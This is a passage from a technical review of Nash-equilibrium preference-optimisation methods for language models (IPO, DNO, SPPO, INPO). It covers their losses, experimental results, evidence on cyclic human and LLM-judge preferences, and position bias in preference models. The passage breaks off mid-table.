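Under the best policy, $h(y,y')$ equals $[\mathcal{P}(y \succ \mu) - \mathcal{P}(y' \succ \mu)]/\beta$.

Estimating these win rates directly would take many comparisons for every response. IPO needs only the winner of each pair, because its loss is

$$\left(h(y_w,y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

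If $y$ beats $y'$ with probability $\mathcal{P}(y \succ y')$, the target for $h(y,y')$ is $+1/(2\beta)$ with that probability and $-1/(2\beta)$ otherwise, so its average is $[\mathcal{P}(y \succ y') - \tfrac12]/\beta$. Because $h$ is a difference between one term for $y$ and one for $y'$, it cannot match an arbitrary set of pairwise targets. The least-squares fit gives each response a term equal to its average target over the responses it is compared with. When both responses are drawn independently from $\mu$, that average is the response's win rate against $\mu$ minus one half, all divided by $\beta$, which is what the best policy requires.

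IPO's squared loss also limits how far one-sided data can push the policy. If one response always wins, DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between winner and loser grows, so training can push the loser's probability towards zero despite the KL penalty. IPO's loss is lowest at a fixed gap. With $\beta = 0.1$ that gap is 5, which multiplies the odds of the winner over the loser by about 148.

IPO trained on stored pairs finds the best reply to the policy that generated them, not a Nash policy. Self-play IPO instead draws new pairs from the policy during training and labels them with a preference model. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* shows that the penalised Nash policy is the only policy that minimises the loss on its own responses.

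Ye and colleagues tested the method on Zephyr-7B-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, with 60,000 training prompts from the public UltraFeedback dataset. A preference model based on Llama-3-8B stood in for human annotators and later judged answers to 3,000 held-out prompts. The online method ran for three rounds, each time refitting its own preference model and restarting the policy from the initial model. The table also gives results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with its own answers.

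| Model | Win rate against offline IPO | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12% | 4.6% |
| Offline DPO | 41% | 9.3% |
| Offline IPO | 50% | 9.4% |
| Online IPO with enhancer | 78% | 17.7% |

The large gain comes from training IPO online. The two offline methods used labels from the same preference model, and replacing DPO's Bradley-Terry loss with IPO's barely changed the AlpacaEval results. IPO won more of the head-to-head comparisons, but Ye and colleagues had tried three penalty weights for IPO and took DPO's from earlier work. They did not train an online version of DPO, so the experiment cannot show whether a reward-based method would have gained as much from fresh data.

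The judge in the direct comparisons had also supplied the training labels, which may have inflated the online method's results. GPT-4 Turbo, which had not supplied labels, also preferred the online model by a wide margin, so the judge's influence probably does not explain the whole gain. Ye and colleagues also departed from the theory by dividing each response's log-probability by its length, because training did not normally converge without this change.

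### Regressing on the win rate

Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, start from the exponential-weights update for self-play, with step size $\eta$. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$\frac1\eta \log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_t(y)} = \mathcal{P}(y \succ \pi_t) - \text{constant}.$$

The left side is the reward that the new policy implies, in the same sense that DPO treats a log-ratio as a score. The right side is the response's win rate against the current policy. As in DPO, the constant cancels when one response is subtracted from another. Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) then treats the update as a regression problem. For two responses, define

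$$z = \sigma\big(\mathcal{P}(y_1 \succ \pi_t) - \mathcal{P}(y_2 \succ \pi_t)\big), \qquad \hat z = \sigma\!\left(\frac1\eta\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi_t(y_1)} - \frac1\eta\log\frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi_t(y_2)}\right).$$

Training minimises the cross-entropy $-z\log\hat z - (1-z)\log(1-\hat z)$, which is lowest when $\hat z = z$. If $y_1$ beats the current policy's responses 70% of the time and $y_2$ beats them 40% of the time, the target $z$ is $\sigma(0.3)$, or 57%.

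Because each target depends only on the two responses and the current policy, the responses can come from any source, including a stronger model. IPO's shortcut, by contrast, requires both responses to come from the opponent. The source still affects accuracy. Rosset and colleagues prove a bound on the squared error of each learned update that shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ with $N$ training pairs but also contains a coverage coefficient. They expect sampling near the current policy to keep that coefficient manageable.

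They also prove that each exact update beats the policy before it. The new policy maximises $\mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi_t) - \tfrac1\eta\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t)$. Leaving the policy unchanged would score exactly one half, so the new policy must score at least that much, which means

$$\mathcal{P}(\pi_{t+1} \succ \pi_t) \ge \frac12 + \frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1} \,\|\, \pi_t).$$

Rosset and colleagues call this monotonic improvement, but the improvement is only over the previous policy. In the earlier three-response cycle, the first self-play update produces a policy that beats its predecessor 50.5% of the time but is further from the Nash policy. DNO's convergence guarantee therefore covers only the average of its policies, although Rosset and colleagues describe an extension based on Nash-MD that covers the final policy.

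### From DNO to repeated DPO

Computing a response's exact win rate against a language model is impractical, so Rosset and colleagues trained with a simpler version of their method. In each round, the current policy writes five responses to each prompt, and a teacher model, GPT-4 Turbo, supplies a sixth. An annotator ranks all six. Training then applies the ordinary DPO loss to pairs with a clear winner, using the current policy as the reference. It also reuses a shrinking share of pairs from earlier rounds.

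This loss treats the target $z$ as 100% for the winner of each pair. In the exact method, $z$ cannot exceed 73%, because two win rates differ by at most 1 and $\sigma(1) = 0.73$. Rosset and colleagues justify the approximation by showing that multiplying the win rates by a constant and dividing $\eta$ by the same constant leaves the ideal update unchanged but brings the targets closer to 0 or 100%. For two responses whose win rates differ by 0.5, a factor of about 6 gives a target of 95%. Pairs with small gaps would need much larger factors, which make learning less efficient, so the method discards them.

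The result is close to running DPO repeatedly on new data. Rosset and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that a carefully designed iterative DPO algorithm could approach the Nash equilibrium of any preference function. That would require labels that reflect win rates, but their experiments obtained labels another way.

GPT-4 Turbo received all six responses together and scored each one on a six-point scale. A response could win a training pair only if it scored 5 or 6. The loser had to score at least two points lower, or one point lower if the winner came from the model being trained. The labels for a prompt come from these scores, so they cannot form a cycle. New rounds used new prompts, so later scores could not complete a cycle either.

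Showing GPT-4 the responses together lets a response's score depend on the other responses, and Rosset and colleagues describe GPT-4 in this role as a "best-effort general preference model". But one list of scores per prompt accounts for every pair in the training data, so a reward model could in principle represent all of them. The experiments therefore test repeated training on fresh, AI-labelled responses, but do not show that the method can optimise preferences that no score can represent.

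### Results and ablations of DNO

Rosset and colleagues reported in 2024 that their method raised the win rate of Orca-2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 7% to 33% on AlpacaEval 2.0, then the best result for a model of its size. Those two figures come from different measures. The raw win rate rose from 7.0% to 34.4%, and the length-controlled rate, which corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers, rose from 10.8% to 33.1%. The run used about 600,000 prompts over six rounds, and each round cost roughly $6,000 for sampling and $34,000 for GPT-4's annotations.

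Smaller runs on UltraFeedback's 60,000 prompts show which parts of the method mattered:

| Training method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.8% | 7.0% |
| Imitating the preferred responses | 11.6% | 8.0% |
| Always treating the teacher's response as the winner | 16.2% | 16.1% |
| DNO's pairs from all rounds, pooled for one pass | 18.6% | 18.3% |
| Offline DPO on stored pairs | 19.5% | 18.2% |
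| DNO, using only pairs the teacher won | 21.6% | 19.2% |
| Full DNO, three rounds | 22.6% | 25.0% |

Training on the pooled pairs from the start did worse than using them round by round, so the full method's advantage did not come only from better pairs. Learning from pairs in which the model's answer beat its teacher's also helped, and by the third round these made up 64% of the new pairs. But the full method's answers were longer than offline DPO's, and the benchmark's length correction reduces its lead from 6.8 to 3.1 percentage points. None of the variants isolates the benefit of a general preference function, because none tests labels that a score could not represent.

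Other tests gave mixed results. In the large run, the score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, rose from 6.88 to 7.42 out of 10 after two rounds, then fell to 6.97 after six. In the smaller run, accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems fell from 63.5% to 54.2%, even though the average over six academic tests rose slightly.

In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) later rebuilt the practical method and applied it to two other models in experiments run in 2024. Three rounds raised the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral 7B. When larger open-weight models replaced GPT-4o as the annotator, the two models kept 62% and 82% of these gains, so the method does not depend on a proprietary annotator.

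The win rate fell by 6 to 10 points when training left out the teacher's responses, the pairs from earlier rounds or the pairs that the teacher lost. Changing the minimum score gap from 1 to 5 changed the win rate by at most 2.4 points, which is surprisingly little for the setting that is supposed to justify the DPO loss. Tsai and colleagues state that the practical method does not inherit DNO's guarantees. They ran each configuration once and used GPT-4o as both teacher and judge in the main runs. As they point out, judges tend to favour models trained on the judges' own outputs, so the size of the gains is uncertain.

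### SPPO

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, fit the same exponential-weights update to one response at a time. Their method, SPPO, is separate from Swamy and colleagues' similarly named SPO. It minimises

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \eta\Big(\hat{\mathcal{P}}(y \succ \pi_t) - \tfrac12\Big)\right)^2,$$

where $\hat{\mathcal{P}}(y \succ \pi_t)$ is the response's average win rate against a handful of samples from the current policy. A response that wins more than half its contests should become more likely, and one that wins fewer should become less likely.

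DPO and IPO constrain only the difference between two responses, so they can leave both less likely than before. Let $a$ and $b$ be the log-ratios of the winner and loser, each multiplied by $\beta$. For one labelled pair the losses are:

| Method | Loss |
|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(a-b)$ |
| IPO | $(a-b-1)^2$ |
| SPPO | $(a-\tfrac12)^2 + (b+\tfrac12)^2$ |

If $a = -1$ and $b = -2$, the preferred response has become less likely, yet IPO's loss is zero. SPPO's loss is 4.5, and it reaches zero only when the preferred response has become more likely and the rejected response less likely.

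When responses are fitted separately, the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1 no longer cancels. Wu and colleagues replace it with $\eta/2$, which is exact if every response wins half its contests. They prove that the average policy approaches a Nash policy, with an error proportional to $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ rounds, if each fit is exact and $\eta$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$.

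Their experiments used three rounds and $\eta = 1000$. Suppose half of the policy's responses, by probability, win 60% of their contests and the other half win 40%. The loss then sets a target for the better half of $e^{100}$ times its current probability, which is impossible because probabilities cannot exceed 1. Training stops long before it reaches such targets, so how far the policy moves depends heavily on the learning rate and the number of steps, which the theorem does not cover.

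Unlike the DNO experiments, these runs used a true preference model, PairRM, which has only 0.4 billion parameters and can represent cyclic preferences. Each round used about 20,000 prompts with five responses each, and training kept only the best and worst responses. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 17.1% to 28.5% for Mistral-7B and from 22.9% to 38.8% for Llama-3-8B. Iterative DPO with the same preference model reached 22.3% on Mistral-7B.

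### INPO

SPPO has to compare each response with several others to estimate its win rate. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, avoid this by extending IPO's shortcut. Their method, INPO, follows ordinary mirror descent on the penalised game:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta}\exp\big(\eta\,\mathcal{P}(y \succ \pi_t)\big).$$

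Let $h_t$ be the difference between two responses' log-ratios, measured relative to the mixture $\pi_t^{1-\eta\beta}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\eta\beta}$ instead of the reference policy. The loss is then

$$\left(h_t(y_w,y_l) - \frac{\eta}{2}\right)^2.$$

If $\eta\beta = 1$, the mixture is the reference policy and the loss is the same as IPO's. Smaller steps keep the new policy close to both the reference policy and the current one. As in IPO, winner-or-loser labels are enough, because they average to win rates when both responses come from the current policy. INPO needs the mixture's probabilities only for responses the current policy has already generated, so it avoids the sampling problem that slows Nash-MD.

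Zhang and colleagues prove that the final policy converges if the step size shrinks over time:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_T) \le \frac{32\,\max(B\beta,1)^2}{\beta^2(T+1)},$$

where $B$ limits how far any response's log-probability may move from its reference value. This has the same form as Nash-MD's bound but is at least four times larger, and it grows further if $B\beta$ exceeds 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the bound after three updates is at least 640, so it does not explain why a three-round experiment works.

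The experiments also relax the loss's condition that the two responses in a pair be drawn independently from the policy. For each prompt, Zhang and colleagues sampled eight responses, ran a tournament to find the best and worst, and trained on that pair. A tournament takes 11 comparisons, while comparing all pairs would take 28. But when pairs are selected this way, the labels no longer average out to the win rates that the update requires.

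The measured gains from INPO were still large. After three rounds, a model based on Llama-3-8B rose from 16.0% to 42.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0 with length control, and from 10.2% to 37.8% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 technical problems. When a Bradley-Terry reward model supplied the labels instead of the preference model, the model reached 37.6% on AlpacaEval, so much of INPO's gain is available without a preference model. Removing the penalty towards the reference policy lowered scores by one point with the preference model and about two with the reward model.

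### Later extensions

Most successors also train in repeated rounds with a regression loss. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) replaces INPO's update with one that uses a prediction of the next change in win rates, which gives a tighter bound on how far the policy is from equilibrium. *RSPO* (2025) adds regularisation to self-play like SPPO's. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the game to image-generating diffusion models. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) shows that SPPO and INPO can also be understood as imitation learning, with the preference function defining the expert to imitate.

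*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) goes further and does without training. The method samples $N$ responses to a prompt, compares every pair with a preference model, solves the resulting game exactly, and draws its answer from the equilibrium mixture. It is the counterpart of best-of-$N$ selection with a reward model, and it works with models whose parameters a developer cannot access.

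The method illustrates the coverage problem. Its duality gap is the sum of how much the best opponent can gain against the policy and how much the policy loses to its worst opponent, so a Nash policy has a gap of zero. Hosseini and colleagues prove that, given enough samples, the gap is at most $3\varepsilon C$, where $\varepsilon$ is the preference model's typical error on pairs of responses from the reference policy and $C$ is one divided by the probability of that policy's least likely response. If the reference policy chose evenly among 1,000 responses, an error of one percentage point would give a bound of 30, which is useless because the gap is never more than 1. Reducing the bound to 0.3 would take an error of a hundredth of a percentage point and about 40,000 samples.

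They also construct cases in which no algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor, so a better way of solving the game would still depend on coverage. Typical prompts seem to be much easier than these worst cases. In tests on three datasets, the method clearly improved on the starting model, and on Reddit summaries it matched the win rate of a fine-tuned model.

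## Whether human preferences are really cyclic

Nash algorithms can handle preferences that no score can represent, so their value depends partly on how common such preferences are. Advocates of these algorithms often say that human preferences are cyclic. This can mean that one person's choices form a cycle, or that majority preferences in a population form one even though each member's preferences are consistent. A weaker claim is that preferences are transitive but their log-odds do not add up as Bradley-Terry requires.

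### Cycles in one person's choices

Papers on language models usually support the claim that human preferences are cyclic by citing earlier work. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a model with a separate cyclic term, cites the psychologist Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), among other works. Tversky asked whether an experimenter could reliably produce cycles, which is a narrower question than whether people's preferences are transitive in general.

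He designed his experiments around a rule that seems reasonable but leads to cycles. Suppose an employer cares most about intelligence but ignores IQ differences of 3 points or less, and in those cases picks the more experienced candidate. Three candidates have IQs of 120, 122 and 124, and those with lower IQs have more experience. The employer picks 120 over 122 and 122 over 124, but 124 over 120.

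Tversky's main experiment used five gambles, *a* to *e*. The prize fell in steps of 25 cents, from $5.00 for *a* to $4.00 for *e*, while the chance of winning rose in steps of 1/24, from 7/24 to 11/24. The participants saw the chances only as sectors of a disc, which made small differences hard to judge. Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who seemed prone to cycles. Each then compared every pair 20 times over five weeks. One participant chose *a* over *b* 75% of the time, *b* over *c* 85%, *c* over *d* 80% and *d* over *e* 85%, but chose *e* over *a* 85% of the time.

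Six of the eight participants violated weak transitivity, and Tversky's statistical test rejected it for five. In a second experiment, 15 students, selected from a group of 36, chose between college applicants. Their choices were intransitive for about 31% of the trios of applicants, compared with the 20% that the best-fitting transitive model predicted.

Later researchers challenged both the statistics and the interpretation. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) pointed out that Tversky's test relied on a standard distribution that does not apply to hypotheses made up of inequalities. Iverson and Falmagne had corrected the test in 1985 and found only one participant's violation still significant.

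Regenwetter and colleagues also argue that a cycle in someone's average choices does not show that the person ever held cyclic preferences. They imagine a professor who always meets a student at whichever of three places is closest to that day's classroom. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, so she ranks the places differently each day. Over many weeks, she chooses A over B two-thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A, although her ranking on any single day has no cycle.

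Someone like this must still satisfy a condition called the triangle inequality:

$$P(A \succ B) + P(B \succ C) - P(A \succ C) \le 1.$$

If she prefers A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time, she must hold both preferences at once at least 80% of the time. Whenever she holds both, she also prefers A to C, so she must prefer A to C at least 80% of the time. Choosing A over C only 70% of the time would break the condition, even though those figures contain no cycle.

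Regenwetter and colleagues found a significant violation of these inequalities for only one of Tversky's eight participants, and not the participant whose choices appear above. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles. Of the 54 resulting data sets, two showed significant violations, both from the same student. Their simulations suggest that the test would detect about 77% of violations drawn at random, so low sensitivity probably does not explain why they found so few.

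This is a good defence of people's consistency but a weaker one of reward models, because the professor's average choices still form a cycle, which no score can represent. Iverson and Falmagne's result is more relevant to reward modelling, because weak transitivity concerns whether a score can rank the average choices. One significant violation among eight people selected for being prone to cycles is little evidence that such violations are common.

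Cycles can be common when an experimenter designs the options to produce them. Butler and Pogrebna (2016), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, built lotteries on the same principle as the earlier policies that chose among the numbers 1 to 9. They report that a cycle can be the most common pattern of choices over such lotteries, even after allowing for transitive preferences combined with random variation. Ordinary answers from a language model may not resemble these lotteries.

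### Majority cycles among consistent people

The three-person table and the three-type population discussed earlier show that majorities can form a cycle even when every individual is consistent. How often this happens depends on how people's rankings vary. Tversky lists seven earlier experiments, including one May published in 1954, with no significant violation of weak transitivity. Regenwetter and colleagues later included May's data among 107 data sets that pooled choices across participants. Only four significantly violated the triangle inequalities, about as many as chance would produce. That result is evidence that individuals are consistent, but it is little evidence about majorities, because a population of consistent people satisfies these inequalities even when its majorities form a cycle.

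Liu and colleagues approach the question mathematically. They assume that each labeller has a strict ranking of all $n$ responses and that labellers' rankings are independent random draws. In one version, every ranking is equally likely. The other uses the Luce model, in which each response has a positive weight and a person builds a ranking from the top, choosing each next response with probability proportional to its weight. The weights must stay within fixed limits as the number of responses grows. For any fixed number of labellers from three upwards, the probability of at least one majority cycle is then at least

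$$1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. With many responses, a cycle is almost certain. With only three responses, about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings produce one.

A cycle among poor responses would not affect which response is best, so Liu and colleagues also calculate the probability that one response beats all the others. With three labellers, this probability falls roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of responses, so having a hundred times as many responses makes such a winner about ten times less likely. With a large panel of labellers, it falls almost in proportion to $1/n$.

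Under the Luce model that Liu and colleagues assume, the preferences of the population that labellers come from have no cycles. A randomly chosen person ranks response $i$ above response $j$ with probability $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)$, where $\lambda$ is a response's weight. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, so a score fits the population's preferences perfectly. Liu and colleagues conclude that, with high probability, reward models cannot capture human preferences, but the cycles behind that conclusion appear only in the majority votes of a small panel.

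Suppose three responses have weights of 4, 2 and 1. The population prefers the first to the second 67% of the time, the second to the third 67% and the first to the third 80%. A random panel of three people nevertheless produces a majority cycle about 2.5% of the time. Twenty responses contain 1,140 trios, so at least one cycle can be likely even when a cycle in any given trio is unlikely. If the number of responses stays fixed and their weights differ, cycles disappear as the panel grows.

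The three panellists' cycle is real if the model will serve only them, but it is sampling error if they stand in for millions of users. The theorem for equally likely rankings has a similar limitation, because equally likely rankings leave every pair tied in the wider population. Lasting majority cycles require groups whose rankings differ in a particular pattern, as in the three-person table, and only data can show whether such groups exist.

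### Why most preference datasets cannot reveal cycles

Detecting a cycle requires at least three responses to the same prompt and a comparison of every pair among them. Many datasets contain only one pair per prompt. A score can always rank the chosen response higher, so adding more such prompts cannot produce a contradiction. More labels for the same pair would measure the strength of that preference but would not reveal a cycle. Full rankings, such as those OpenAI collected for InstructGPT, cannot reveal cycles within one person's answers either.

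*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which presents a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, points out that even three answers per prompt may not be enough to reveal a cycle. If B beats both A and C, the comparison between A and C cannot complete a cycle.

When all three comparisons exist, noise can create apparent cycles. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides a rough measure of this noise. Its participants chose between two assistant responses and later repeated some of the comparisons. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 cases. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had first called it slightly better.

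Suppose each choice reflects the person's true preference with probability $q$, independently of the others. Agreement between two attempts is then $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, and a rate of 68% implies that $q$ is 80%. If a person with a perfectly consistent ranking labels each pair in a trio once with this accuracy, the labels form a cycle with probability

$$q^2(1-q) + (1-q)^2 q = q(1-q) = 16\%.$$

The same calculation for other cases shows how difficult raw cycle counts are to interpret:

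| Source of one label per pair | Trios that appear cyclic |
|---|---|
| A real majority cycle with two-thirds majorities, one consistent annotator per trio | 0% |
| Bradley-Terry scores one point apart | 13% |
| A consistent ranking, each label 80% accurate | 16% |
| Coin flips | 25% |
| A real majority cycle with two-thirds majorities, a different annotator for each pair | 33% |

A real majority cycle can therefore produce many cyclic trios or none, depending on who labels each pair. Distinguishing such a cycle from noise requires labeling each pair many times. With about 100 labels per pair, a 60% majority is two standard errors above an even split, so establishing one cycle of that strength would take around 300 labels across all three pairs for a single prompt.

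Even that would not show where the cycle comes from. If two-thirds of the labels favour A over B, B over C and C over A, individual labellers may have cyclic preferences, or the labellers may fall into three groups, each with a different consistent ranking. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports that pairwise comparisons are not enough to identify the types of labeller behind them, and that rankings of three or more responses are needed.

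Several projects discuss cyclic human preferences without measuring how often they occur. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* tests its model on cycles built from UltraFeedback, whose responses have separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. It compares some pairs of responses on one quality and other pairs on another, and selects trios whose results form a loop. These cycles show what the model can represent, but not that anyone's overall judgements are cyclic.

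*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a family of reward models, states that human preferences are often intransitive but treats cycles as a data problem. Its developers corrected or gave less weight to labels that formed cycles and contradicted a trusted reward model, then trained a Bradley-Terry model. Their full procedure, which combined human and AI labelling, agreed with human judgements 93% of the time on objective questions and 84% on subjective ones, compared with 81% and 76% for human annotation alone. This supports the procedure as a whole but does not show that every cycle it removed was a mistake.

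### Cycles in language-model judges

There are more direct measurements for language models used as judges, because their comparisons are easy to repeat. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) used two OpenAI models to compare answers from four trios of language models on AlpacaEval's prompts. *LFQA-HP-1M* tested three judges on long answers, and *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested a small Llama model on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. All these judges date from 2025 or earlier.

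| Judge | Cycle rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% | Xu and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | *LFQA-HP-1M* |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 10.8% | *Pairwise or Pointwise?* |
| Llama-4 | 12.2% | *LFQA-HP-1M* |
| Gemini-2.5 | 15.3% | *LFQA-HP-1M* |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% | Xu and colleagues |

The studies used different prompts and counting rules, so small differences between rows mean little. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate is close to the 25% that coin flips would produce. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model could not tell which answers were better and relied on biases instead. GPT-4-Turbo's rate was highest when all three models in a trio were similarly capable. This fits the same explanation, since biases have more influence when answers are close in quality.

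One such bias is a preference for whichever answer appears first. If a judge always picks the first answer and sees the pairs in the orders A–B, B–C and C–A, it will choose A over B, B over C and C over A, which forms a cycle without any judgement of quality. Xu and colleagues reduced this effect by presenting every pair in both orders and averaging the results. Some cycles remained, so they conclude that position bias is a major cause but not the only one.

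The remaining cycles mostly disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over prompts. GPT-4-Turbo's average preferences among 20 language models contained no cycles. The strength of its preferences still did not add up exactly, so a model's rank could depend on which opponent it faced. Xu and colleagues therefore compared every pair of models and fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the results. This raised the rank correlation with a public leaderboard based on human votes from 95.0% to 96.4%. A single score per model was therefore a useful summary even though some individual judgements were cyclic.

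*Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) reports that removing cycles from judges' preferences improved response selection, model ranking and instruction tuning, and concludes that most of the cycles were noise. However, *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains some cycles in a model's repeated choices as a mixture of several consistent rankings, much like the professor's three rankings. If so, removing those cycles would hide real variation in what the model prefers.

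Cyclic preferences in AI judges are poor evidence about people, but they matter when an AI judge supplies the training labels, as in most of the language-model experiments described earlier. A preference model fitted to those labels could learn the judge's position bias as if it were a preference. Showing the judge each pair in both orders is an easier remedy than changing the training target.

### Transitive preferences that do not add up

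Preferences can violate the Bradley-Terry model without forming a cycle, and competitive games offer much larger datasets for studying this than human judgements of text do. Elo ratings, used in chess, follow the Bradley-Terry formula. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) shows that these ratings can fail to rank the best player first even when the game is fully transitive.

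In their example, player 1 beats each of the others with probability $\gamma$, and player 2 beats player 3 with probability $\delta$. Both probabilities exceed one half, so player 1 is the best. If every pair plays equally often, fitted ratings follow total win rates, and player 2 ranks first whenever

$$(1-\gamma) + \delta > 2\gamma, \quad\text{or}\quad \delta > 3\gamma - 1.$$

With $\gamma = 55\%$ and $\delta = 90\%$, the fitted ratings give player 1 only a 41% chance of beating player 2. Player 2 ranks higher because it beats player 3 so often. The five-voter example has the same structure, with $\gamma = 60\%$ and $\delta = 100\%$. The error cannot occur in this family of games if the best player wins at least two-thirds of the time.

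Bertrand and colleagues fit games like this by giving each player a strength $u$ and a consistency $v$. Player $i$ then beats player $j$ with probability $\sigma(v_i v_j(u_i-u_j))$. If all the consistencies are positive, the stronger player is always more likely to win, but a more consistent player beats weaker opponents more reliably. A strength gap of 1 gives the stronger player a 73% chance of winning when both consistencies are 1, and 88% when one is 2 and the other is 1.

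They applied the method to 4.7 million online chess games between strong players and 1.7 million games of the strategy game StarCraft II. For pairs of chess players with more than 80 games against each other, the fitted model was fully transitive. The StarCraft model was less clearly transitive, even for pairs with more than 200 games. Across a wider collection of games, the method generally predicted unseen match-ups better than Elo.

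The title's claim that real-world games are transitive is too broad. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) cites evidence of non-transitivity among Go-playing programs and in human chess itself. Evidence from games also doesn't show how people judge text, although the uneven attention described earlier could have an effect similar to that of uneven consistency.

### How large the effect must be

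For three responses, the log-odds of preferring the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first each equal exactly a score gap plus the same number $c$, the cyclic part. In the earlier example of 73%, 73% and 65%, the neighbouring scores are 0.54 apart and $c$ is 0.46.

Suppose the scores rank A above B and B above C. If the cyclic part favours C over A, people prefer C to A only when it exceeds the whole gap between the two scores. If it runs the other way, it favours B over A and C over B, and a smaller cyclic part can reverse a preference. Once it exceeds the gap between A and B, people prefer B to A. If it also exceeds the gap between B and C, the preferences form a cycle. Otherwise people prefer B to both A and C, so their preferences are transitive but the wrong response has the highest score, as in Bertrand and colleagues' example.

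If A scores 1 point above B, the score predicts that people choose A 73% of the time, so the prediction must be wrong by more than 23 percentage points before most people prefer B. If the gap is 0.1 points, an error of about 2.5 percentage points is enough. Small cyclic effects therefore matter mainly when the leading responses are nearly tied, and then people only slightly prefer the better one.

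With a KL penalty, the policy changes gradually instead of switching at a threshold. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* proves that the Nash policy approaches a reward-based policy as the non-additive part of the payoff shrinks, and that the difference is, to a first approximation, proportional to that part. For example, with scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, a uniform reference policy, $\beta = 1$ and the log-odds payoff, the reward-based policy gives the three responses probabilities of 50.6%, 30.7% and 18.6%. Adding a cyclic part of 0.1 that favours the first response over the second changes the Nash policy's probabilities to 51.2%, 29.8% and 19.0%.

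## Which model predicts judgements better, and at what cost

Even if cycles are rare, a preference model could be worth fitting if it predicts ordinary judgements more accurately than a reward model's scores do. Most accuracy tests measure only this, because they compare one good response with one or more worse ones. Perfect scores would rank every such pair correctly, so any advantage for the preference model on these tests must come from processing the two responses together.

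### Building a preference model

Ye and colleagues put the prompt and both responses, labelled A and B, into one text and fine-tune a language model to continue it with the letter of the preferred response. The probability that the model assigns to "A" is its estimate of how likely people are to prefer response A.

Some developers instead add a classification layer after the last token, and Munos and colleagues have the model answer "1" or "2". *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* criticises such choices as ad hoc because the theory gives no reason to prefer one template over another.

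Newer preference models often write out their reasoning before giving a judgement. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on one of NVIDIA's language models, describes a judge that takes a conversation and two candidate replies and writes about the strengths and weaknesses of each. It then gives each reply a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and ranks the pair on a scale from 1 to 6. NVIDIA trained it by reinforcement learning, with a larger penalty the further its scores and ranking were from the labels in the data. Each reply gets its own score, but that score can change with the other reply, so it is still a function of both responses.

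### Position bias

A language model processes text from left to right, so it reads the first response without having seen the second. Swapping the two can therefore change which one it chooses. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect on JudgeBench, a benchmark of 350 difficult pairs in which one response is correct. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model with no special training chose correctly 67% of the time in one order and 42% in the other.

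Ye and colleagues randomly switch the order of the two responses during training so that position does not predict the label. According to *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, the output still depends heavily on the order after this shuffling. Averaging the results from both orders removes this dependence completely but doubles the number of model calls.

Whitehouse and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by rewarding their judge only when it chose correctly in both orders. On a set of 12,700 pairs with checkable answers, the share of verdicts that changed with the order fell from 37% to 29%, but accuracy in each order stayed at about 58–59%.

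### Accuracy with matched training

Ye and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry reward model and a preference model from the same starting model on the same data. They tested both on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a model picks the better of two responses. These are the 2024 results, as percentages correct:

| Starting model | Method | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
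| Gemma-2B | Reward model | 95.0 | 40.8 | 81.2 | 74.2 |
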